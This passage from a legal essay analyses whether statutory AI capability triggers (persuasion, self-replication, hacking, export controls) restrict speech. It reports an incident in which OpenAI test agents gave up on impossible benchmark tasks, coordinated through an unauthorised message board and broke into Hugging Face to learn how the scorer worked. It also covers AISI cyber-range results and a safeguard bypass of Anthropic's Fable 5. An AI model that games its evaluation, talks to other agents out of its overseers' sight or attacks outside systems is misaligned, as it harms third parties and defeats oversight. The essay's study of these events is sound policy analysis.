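| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by having them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have written in their place. The AI still did better when it could send replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed.

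The final experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

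A legislature could turn the donation experiment into a trigger by imposing duties on any model that changes people's spending by more than a set amount. The threshold would be a sum of money and would not mention any topic or opinion. But people chose to give because they read what the AI wrote about how a donation would help. Persuasion is therefore an informational capability, and a trigger based on it conflicts with the warning in *Sorrell* that fear of persuasion does not justify silencing speech. Most of these conversations were also about public policy, where free speech protection is strongest.

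The study's results support one reply from the state. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The state could argue that a large number of claims overwhelms a reader's judgment, which would make AI persuasion more like the trading signals in *Vartuli* than like an argument.

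The evidence doesn't go that far. The researchers could not tell whether each claim added something, whether more claims raised the chance that one would suit the reader, or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case. All three explanations depend on the reader taking in what the messages say. When the researchers slowed the AI, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. The same relationship between claims and persuasion held among the human persuaders, and nobody would call a debater's speech conduct because she knows many facts.

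The state could instead act against false speech such as fraud and defamation, which have long been outside full protection. But it could not rely on falsehood alone, because the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to create a general exception for false statements. The state could also limit how fast any chatbot may send text, whatever the subject. This would be content-neutral on its face, like a limit on a loudspeaker's volume, but it would also slow down a person who wanted a contract summarised. And if legislators said they had adopted the limit to make arguments less convincing, a court would doubt that their interest was unrelated to suppressing speech.

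### Does the harm need someone to understand the message?

The cases suggest asking of any capability trigger whether the harm depends on someone understanding the message. The Court has not put it in those words, but this question explains its results fairly well. The PKK could use the legal training only by learning it, and Chiles's clients could respond to her only by understanding what she told them. A water valve, by contrast, opens whether or not anyone understands the command. If the harm depends on a person's understanding, the statute is likely to face First Amendment review, however it describes the result.

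The question is whether a person understands the content, which is slightly different from whether they read it. A flashing image can cause a seizure in a person with epilepsy who sees it but gets no message from it. A law against sending such images to hurt people would not restrict any idea.

Instructions are harder to classify when the person following them doesn't know what the result will be. Suppose a chatbot tells a novice to paste a line of code into her computer, and the code deletes her employer's files. The code would work whether or not she understood it, but she pasted it because she understood the chatbot's instruction. A law against giving such advice would regulate speech, although a state could punish the advice as part of a crime if someone gave it in order to destroy the files.

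*Vartuli* doesn't fit the test perfectly, because the customers there understood the word "buy" and the Second Circuit still denied protection. That result is hard to reconcile with *Chiles*, where the Court protected words that the state regarded as the means of delivering treatment. A state would be safer citing *Vartuli* for commands that only software receives.

By this test, the extortion in SB 53's branch (B) is an informational harm, because it requires a victim who understands the threat. The state can still punish it because the threat is integral to a crime, which is the first of Gorsuch's two kinds of incidental burden. The state can therefore regulate a harm that depends on understanding, but it has to defend the rule as a restriction on speech.

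## Do self-replication and unsupervised action fall outside speech?

When an AI system copies itself to another computer, the copy runs whether or not anyone understands what happened. If a trigger avoids free speech review when the harm doesn't depend on a person understanding a message, self-replication should be among the legally safest triggers a legislature could choose. Unsupervised action is a broader category that can include speech, because an agent working alone can publish an essay as well as open a valve.

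### Copying itself and escaping control

Self-replication means that an AI system obtains its own weights, copies them to another machine and gets a working copy running there, without a person doing it for the system. Loss of control is broader and means that a system keeps operating in ways that the people responsible for it did not authorise and cannot readily correct or stop. Self-replication makes this worse because switching off the original leaves the copies running. SB 53's branch (C), on evading the control of a developer or user, covers loss of control without mentioning replication.

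The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into component tasks and measures how often models complete them in controlled settings. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that these results don't show that a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions.

Component scores can be misleading. If replication took five consecutive steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. A persistent system could retry failed steps, so the true figure might be much higher, but we can't tell from the component scores alone.

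How much that gap matters depends on the level of review. If the trigger isn't about speech, the state needs only a rational basis, and a rise from 5% to 60% easily supplies one. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would want evidence closer to real conditions. In either case, the state's test has an advantage over a test of weapons knowledge, because an evaluator scores replication by checking whether the copy is running and doesn't have to judge what anyone would learn from it.

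A developer could argue that weights are information, so copying them is the "dissemination" that *Sorrell* called speech. But a biological virus also transmits information when it copies itself, and quarantine is not considered a restriction on expression. Kennedy's opinion in *Sorrell* cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) as one of its precedents for treating dissemination as speech. *Bartnicki* protected people who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call, but did not extend that protection to whoever intercepted it. Similarly, any right researchers have to publish a model's weights would not cover a model that copies those weights to a server.

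Loss of control is slightly harder to classify, because an escaped system might do its damage with words. For example, it might cause a deadly panic by sending false emergency messages, and that harm would depend on people understanding and believing the warnings. But a duty to prevent escape would apply equally to a system that sent no messages, which gives the state a good argument that any burden on speech is incidental.

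### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

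The benchmark's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30 to 40% of its targets through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for another way to get a passing score. One of them set up a message board in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and by July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

On July 11 most of that activity turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

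No user had asked for any of this. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they acknowledged in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their tasks. They also received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have treated as instructions. According to OpenAI, an internal research model drove most of the incident under reduced safeguards, and the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

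Hugging Face at first knew only that an autonomous agent had broken in. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company told law enforcement about the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. After OpenAI did so, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to the same article.

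The counts are estimates. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which they describe as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. But OpenAI's summary also reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems, which are the findings that matter most for a legislature.

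The intrusion makes it harder for a developer to call unsupervised cyberattacks conjectural, although it was not a catastrophe as SB 53 defines the term. OpenAI's technical report records that agents were already communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

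### Who was speaking, and who was listening?

The intrusion began with a dataset uploaded to Hugging Face. Such an upload would normally be a publication, but this one did its damage because Hugging Face's software processed it, and it would have done the same damage if nobody had ever read the file. A law against this kind of upload would have no more to do with expression than a law against opening the valve.

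The messages on the board are difficult to place outside speech, because everyone would call them speech if people had written them. Many were in heavily compressed but recognisable English, and the attack grew through them, as one agent posted a discovery and hundreds of others took it up. Wijk and colleagues found that a single coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others, often ones with little budget left, for experiments that risked failing their own tasks.

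But no person wrote the messages or was meant to read them. Barthold's argument that the public may receive information whatever its source applies only if some member of the public wants to receive it. OpenAI could try to claim the messages as its own expression, but it would then be claiming a plan to break into another company as its own.

The harm did depend on one model interpreting what another had written. But if interpretation by software counted as understanding, the First Amendment would cover almost all traffic between computers, including the commands a valve controller receives. The reasons for protecting speech that the Second Circuit listed in *Vartuli*, such as the search for truth and self-government, concern people. Someone who thinks AI systems have minds and interests of their own might want to extend those reasons to them, but current law gives AI systems no speech rights.

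If a court treated the agents' messages as speech, the state could still argue, as it can with extortion, that the messages that organised the intrusion were integral to a crime.

That fallback wouldn't justify a general ban on agents messaging one another. If two people tell their assistants to arrange a protest, the assistants may settle the time and place between themselves. Even if the users never read the exchange, it carries out their decision to assemble and speak, so a ban would burden their rights. Requiring a developer to isolate its test agents would burden almost no one's rights, because people aren't using those agents to reach each other. A rule about "agent communication" wouldn't distinguish between the two cases.

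### Whose act is it?

The leading appellate ruling on an AI agent that takes actions came a few weeks after the intrusion, in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy things for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

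The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) read "whoever" in the federal statute to mean a person or a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't access a computer in the statute's sense. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith therefore concluded that the shopper accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals, and he followed the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

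He limited the holding, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and whether a company might control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. The full court let the ruling stand in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon amended its suit, and the trial judge's decision to allow claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads became public on December 1 (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

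Smith decided the appeal without discussing free speech. Even the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which regularly litigate speech cases and filed in support of Perplexity, did not claim that the assistant's clicks were expression. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argued that the court should read the hacking statute narrowly, because journalists and researchers rely on similar automated tools to investigate online platforms. This concern about the law's effect on later speech would carry weight against a broadly drafted rule on agents, but it leaves open whether an agent's operations are themselves speech.

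The ruling is hard to apply to the July intrusion. The federal statute punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer, but the Hugging Face intrusion involved no shopper, and OpenAI had not sent its agents there. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI controlled them, a question Smith left open, but it is quite possible that under existing hacking law no person would count as having intended the break-in. That possibility strengthens the case for a safety statute that puts duties on developers before a break-in occurs.

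Civil law has moved further. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes that agents pull AI "from content into conduct", and cites a California statute that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

That statute complicates another free speech argument, that an agent's behaviour expresses its developer's choices. Some of those choices could be called expressive, such as how an agent addresses people and which requests it declines. But buildings also express their architects' choices, and they must still meet fire codes. The argument is weakest when the agent does what its developer told it not to do, as happened in July. It is also hard to reconcile with Perplexity's position in court that the assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs. Judges are likely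 to notice if a developer describes an agent as the user's tool when sued and as the developer's own voice when a legislature regulates it.

### An agent that runs a campaign

Treating the agent as the user's tool helps a state less when the user wants to speak. Suppose a candidate for a state senate gives an agent $50,000 and tells it to win her primary. Over the next month, without anyone checking its work, it books halls, buys advertising, writes four thousand versions of an email and answers voters who reply.

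Booking a hall is a transaction, and a rule that applied to all agents' contracts could cover it. The emails have an effect only because voters read them. Buying advertising is also a transaction, but since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech. A law that barred agents from buying political advertising but no other kind would resemble Kennedy's hypothetical ban on selling ink to certain magazines.

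It is less clear whose speech the emails are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on slop and swarms proposes a test borrowed from copyright law, based on how much a human contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article passes, while a campaign operative who gives a swarm of agents a general objective but contributes nothing to any particular message fails. Output at a pace or scale that no human could oversee would be presumed to have no human speaker, though the operator could rebut that presumption.

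The test is somewhat plausible when a candidate never learns what her AI agent promised. But candidates have long signed letters they did not read. The essay would probably reply that a human wrote those letters, and that the campaign's protection derives from the writer's rights. The candidate's protection would then depend on whether she hired a person or bought software, even if the voter receives the same text.

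Voters' interest in reading what AI writes is the bigger problem for the test. The essay answers that the Court's right-to-listen cases involved human speakers, and it cites a court that refused to recognise a right to listen to captive macaques. But AI, unlike macaques, can inform voters, and a voter reading an accurate comparison of two tax plans has much the same interest in it whether a person or an AI wrote it. The essay argues more persuasively that, after *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a listener needs a concrete interest in specific content to sue, so a general wish to hear from AI is not enough.

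A state that banned "autonomous AI electioneering", the essay's example, would single out a subject at the centre of free speech protection. A court would be unlikely to treat the messages as conduct just because no one supervised them. SB 53 avoids this problem because under branch (B) a lack of oversight counts only alongside a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and publishing is neither.

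A broader law could affect the campaign without targeting it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI AGENT Act, a 2026 Senate bill that would require consumer agents to have documented, revocable authorisation from their users and to keep records of their actions. If the bill covered the candidate's agent, it would apply to both her emails and her hall bookings. The burden on her speech would probably count as incidental, unless officials used the records to find out what campaigns were saying.

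### Automated AI research

An agent that does AI research acts to produce knowledge. For example, a laboratory's agent might train two hundred small models over a weekend, find that one change to the training method makes them much more capable, and write up the result as a scientific paper. Training the models uses computers and electricity, and it could go wrong even if no one reads the paper.

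People usually worry about automated research because it could speed up the creation of more dangerous systems. Researchers might read an agent's paper and use what they learn to build a stronger model, which would make the finding informational. But if the agent uses the same finding directly to train its own successor, the finding is functional, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone learning from it.

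A laboratory could argue that even its experiments deserve protection, because they produce the findings it publishes. Courts have accepted a version of this argument for people who film the police. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute brief cites a federal trial court that compared automated data collection to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes, and says researchers already use language models to generate hypotheses and conduct experiments. The comparison fits an agent that gathers public data better than one that trains powerful new models. Laboratories follow safety rules on radiation and pathogens even though they publish their results, and a rule on how an agent may run large training jobs could be defended on the same ground.

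The defence would fail if the rule depended on what the agent found. SB 53's three branches don't mention automated research, so a legislature that wanted to add it would have to decide how to define the trigger. A trigger based on operations would cover systems that can train and launch their successors without human review. If the trigger instead covered systems that can discover how to make AI more powerful, it would be based on knowledge and would invite the same challenge as a weapons trigger, with a less obvious danger to justify it.

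## Is finding a software flaw speech, and is exploiting it an act?

A discovery about a software flaw, like one about how to train better models, can do harm through a person who reads it or through an AI agent that uses it directly. But the step from reading to using is much shorter for a software flaw. The sentence "this page never checks who is asking" helps both the engineer who has to repair the page and the attacker who wants to exploit it. An agent can also write that sentence in its own notes and act on it a second later.

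SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A legislature might prefer to cover any model that is good at hacking, even one that cannot yet attack on its own. Whether that trigger would still be based on action depends on which part of hacking the model is good at.

### Four stages of an attack

Suppose a hospital's appointment system shows a patient's record to anyone who types in the record number, because its programmers forgot to make it check permissions. A model could contribute to the theft of those records at four stages.

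The model could explain this type of flaw in general terms. For example, if a student asks why websites leak private data, it could describe missing permission checks, as many textbooks do. The explanation has no effect on the hospital if nobody reads it.

Given the hospital's code, the model could find the flaw and report which page lacks the check. That report is worth much more to a thief than a textbook, and it wasn't public before. But it has no effect until a person understands it and has time to act on it. According to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, the AI company Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May 2026, and 97 of the flaws had patches. Mozilla's Firefox team had already fixed 271 bugs found by an Anthropic model, all in a single release.

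The model could write an exploit, in this case a short program that requests every record number in turn and saves the replies. The program does nothing until someone starts it, but that person needn't understand it or learn anything from it. The ability to write exploits therefore fits neither the definition of an informational capability nor that of a functional one. People can also learn from exploits. A security researcher studies one to judge how serious a flaw is, and the hospital's engineers might run one against a test copy to see whether their repair worked.

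Finally, it could run the exploit against the live system, and the records would leave the hospital without anyone reading a word. That is an act in the same sense as opening the water company's valve.

An unsupervised agent attacking the hospital would do all of this work itself, and would write down its finding and its program as it went. Only the agent would use them, so the finding would be as much a part of the attack as the final command. If the same finding goes to a person, it is a report. A statute that refers only to "finding vulnerabilities" therefore covers both an act and a communication.

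### What models can already do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

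AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, starting after the attacker has got inside. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model did better on it in May and was also the first to solve a second range, Cooling Tower.

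| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
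| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The early results are weak evidence of how models would perform against well-protected companies. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy is a harder test. It has stronger security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models had to find weaknesses, work out how to use them and carry out the attack, all without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, failed every attempt. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged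 organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

This result also has caveats, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. A real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team watching it.

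Testers can also measure exploit writing separately. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI produced with the US government's AI testing centre, used 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. The benchmark gives the model a flaw and scores how far it gets towards taking control. The strongest models took control in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never did, but it completed The Last Ones once.

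So a model can fail at the hardest exploit writing and still carry out a whole attack on a weak network, presumably because easier techniques are enough there. The reverse also seems possible. Because a model doesn't have to master the four stages in order, a trigger based on one stage will miss some models that are dangerous at another.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had originally intended Mythos 5, which is especially good at finding vulnerabilities, for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking.

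On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until the department changed or withdrew it.

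This kind of order is called an "is informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of regulation odd, because it concerns users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

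Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, recorded losing access at 9:59 pm Eastern (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

Two weeks later the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day.

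### A cyber weapon or a few known bugs?

The government acted because security researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could do it, so could foreign adversaries. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

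Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much smaller. The company said it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

The two descriptions place the model at different stages. Identifying vulnerabilities means finding flaws and producing a list for a person to read, whereas an operable weapon is at least a working exploit. Neither side claimed that Fable had attacked anyone.

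Anthropic's later account of the findings was closer to Sacks's description. According to gmagazine, the technique had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested reproduced that code, including the small and much less capable Haiku 4.5. If that is right, both sides could have been describing the same evidence, because code that exploits a minor flaw does work but is hardly a weapon in the ordinary sense. "Operability" covers the stage a model reaches but not the seriousness of the flaw.

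Nobody outside the dispute can settle it from public evidence. Krikorian complains that the government published no technical finding and no threshold that the model had crossed. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control office, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

### Why defenders want the same ability

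Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic privately showed her the research paper behind the dispute, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that defenders must constantly find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and that removing the disputed ability would make the model worse at that work. According to Kahn (2026), she also thinks Fable's value to defenders outweighs any risk from attackers using the technique. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

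Her argument is strongest for finding flaws and writing exploits. Engineers often can't be sure a repair works until they have tried to trigger the flaw again, and a program that triggers a flaw is the beginning of an exploit. A rule that stopped models from producing such programs would hinder a hospital testing its own software as well as a thief trying to break in.

Governments made this mistake in 2013, when they added controls on "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the controls, says the wording was so broad that it covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Although "intrusion software" seems to describe what a program does, the controls threatened people who were telling each other about bugs.

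She goes too far in saying that the controls did nothing to impede attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best models anyone could download performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Restricting a leading closed model might therefore deny attackers its abilities for some months, a delay that even Krikorian thinks has some value. It is unclear whether those months are worth more to attackers or defenders.

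For free speech law, her argument is about tailoring, since a ban on finding flaws would burden many useful bug reports. The argument has little force against a rule on running exploits without permission. Such a rule would not affect security testers, because they have permission from the system owners who hire them.

### What did Anthropic export?

The letter did not mention any of these stages. It required a licence for two models, and the legal argument afterwards was about whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting something. Rozenshtein separates three things that might count as the export: the weights, access to the running model, and the model's outputs.

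The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

Access to a model is harder to call an export. Tech Policy Press notes that treating it as one makes access to an AI capability comparable to controlled technical knowledge. But in a 2016 rule, the export control office said that potential access to a technology does not release it, because such access reveals nothing about the technology. The office has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object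 code, with difficulty, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

Export rules may also cover a model's outputs. They control "technology", defined as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some of a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* is more confident, because the rules depend on what the information is, not on who or what produced it. It also reports tests in which models from four American developers answered plain questions about weapons. Under the separate rules for military goods, each model's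 answers probably included controlled information in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

The export rules exempt published information, but Just Security argues that the exemption won't cover every model output, because an answer to one user isn't a publication. It also notes that models can combine public facts into something new, which makes SB 53's "substantially similar" exclusion hard to apply too.

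None of this clearly supports the June letter, which named the models and not particular answers. But it does show how poorly export law fits the distinction between telling and doing. General explanations of a class of flaw are mostly published already, so they would usually be exempt. The rules could cover an unpublished finding about a specific program. But if a foreign customer tells an agent to attack a network and the agent does it, the customer may receive only news that the attack worked, and it is hard to say what technology that transfers. The outputs theory therefore applies most easily to information, where the First Amendment argument is strongest, and least easily to the attack itself.

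The treatment of code shows the same mismatch. Giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, while giving them object code does not. But in cases such as *Junger*, courts protected source code because people can read it.

If the government had won on the outputs theory, it would have committed itself to saying that it was restricting information. A judge could have asked, citing *Sorrell*, why the restriction wasn't based on content. The government would have had decent replies. Courts defer to the executive on national security, as they did in *Humanitarian Law Project*, and foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. The letter also did not forbid Americans to use the models, although they lost access anyway.

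### Informational materials and the suit nobody finished

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, was one of the American users that lost access. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to set aside the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

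The company argued that no statute authorised the order. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reports that it said Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question as large as the regulation of AI, and that it also relied on the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its outputs arguably qualify.

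The Berman argument is close to a claim that a model's answers are speech. Its obvious weakness was that the amendment limits the emergency powers statute, while Lutnick had relied on a different statute that contains no such limit. The argument would therefore have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on emergency powers. It is also too broad if it covers every output, because it would then exempt a working exploit as fully as a newspaper.

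The digital rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional speech concerns as restricting encryption did, and that "code is speech". The comparison is imperfect because Bernstein and Junger wanted to share programs they had written, whereas Fable's users never receive Anthropic's code. Those users lost access to the model's answers, so a reader's right to information would have been a better basis for their claim.

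No judge ruled on any of this. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, and it was not a party to Legion's suit. As part of the settlement, it trained a new filter that blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Record, and government researchers tested and endorsed the filter. Legion dropped its case once access returned. One of its lawyers said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

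Even a ruling might not have settled whether finding a flaw differs from exploiting one. If the judge had agreed that the Commerce Department lacked authority, she would have had no reason to consider the First Amendment.

### Which stages can a functional trigger name?

Running an exploit against a system without its owner's permission is the only stage that a legislature can confidently call an act. The damage doesn't depend on what anyone understood, and a cyber range test can show whether a model is capable of running such an exploit by recording whether the model took over the network.

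A statute can also cover finding flaws and writing exploits as steps in an attack that the system carries out itself. Zero Energy tested roughly that combination. In such an attack, the model sends the flaw it finds to its own scaffold, so covering that step doesn't burden a researcher who wants a bug report.

A trigger based on exploit writing alone is riskier. A court following *Corley* would probably treat exploit code as speech because programmers can learn from it, but apply intermediate scrutiny because the law targets what the code makes a computer do. The law could survive that scrutiny if the state limited the trigger to working exploits for serious flaws and scored them by running them. The state would also have to show that models make such attacks easier than they already are. To dispute this, a challenger would bring evidence such as Anthropic's claim that every model it tried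 could reproduce the Fable exploit.

Explaining software flaws and finding them to report to a person are informational capabilities. A trigger based on either is open to the same free speech challenge as one based on weapons knowledge, and the state would find it harder to defend because most people who want bug reports want to fix the bugs.

A trigger that covers only the legally safest stage would miss a model that writes superb exploits for human criminals but cannot sustain an attack by itself. The criminals would be breaking existing hacking laws, but the trigger would not have required the developer to test for that ability or guard against its misuse. A legislature that wants to cover such models has to name exploit writing in the trigger and be ready to defend the law under intermediate scrutiny.

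## What if the trigger is an action but the rule restricts a system that also speaks?

Suppose a legislature picks the safest trigger it can find, a model's ability to take over a defended network without human help, and bans companies from offering any model that has it to the public. The trigger concerns an act, but the ban also stops the model from helping a nurse check drug interactions or a novelist fix her dialogue. Legion LegalTech lost its model in a similar way when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June.

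A developer challenging the ban would concede that hacking isn't speech but object to everything else the law restricts. The most useful precedents for that objection don't involve AI.

### A bookshop closed for prostitution

In autumn 1982 a deputy sheriff went undercover at an adult bookshop in Kenmore, New York. He saw customers performing sexual acts on the premises, and men offered him sex for money at least four times. He reported that the managers knew. If a building was used for prostitution, state law required courts to close it for all purposes for a year. The owners objected that closing the shop would stop them from selling books.

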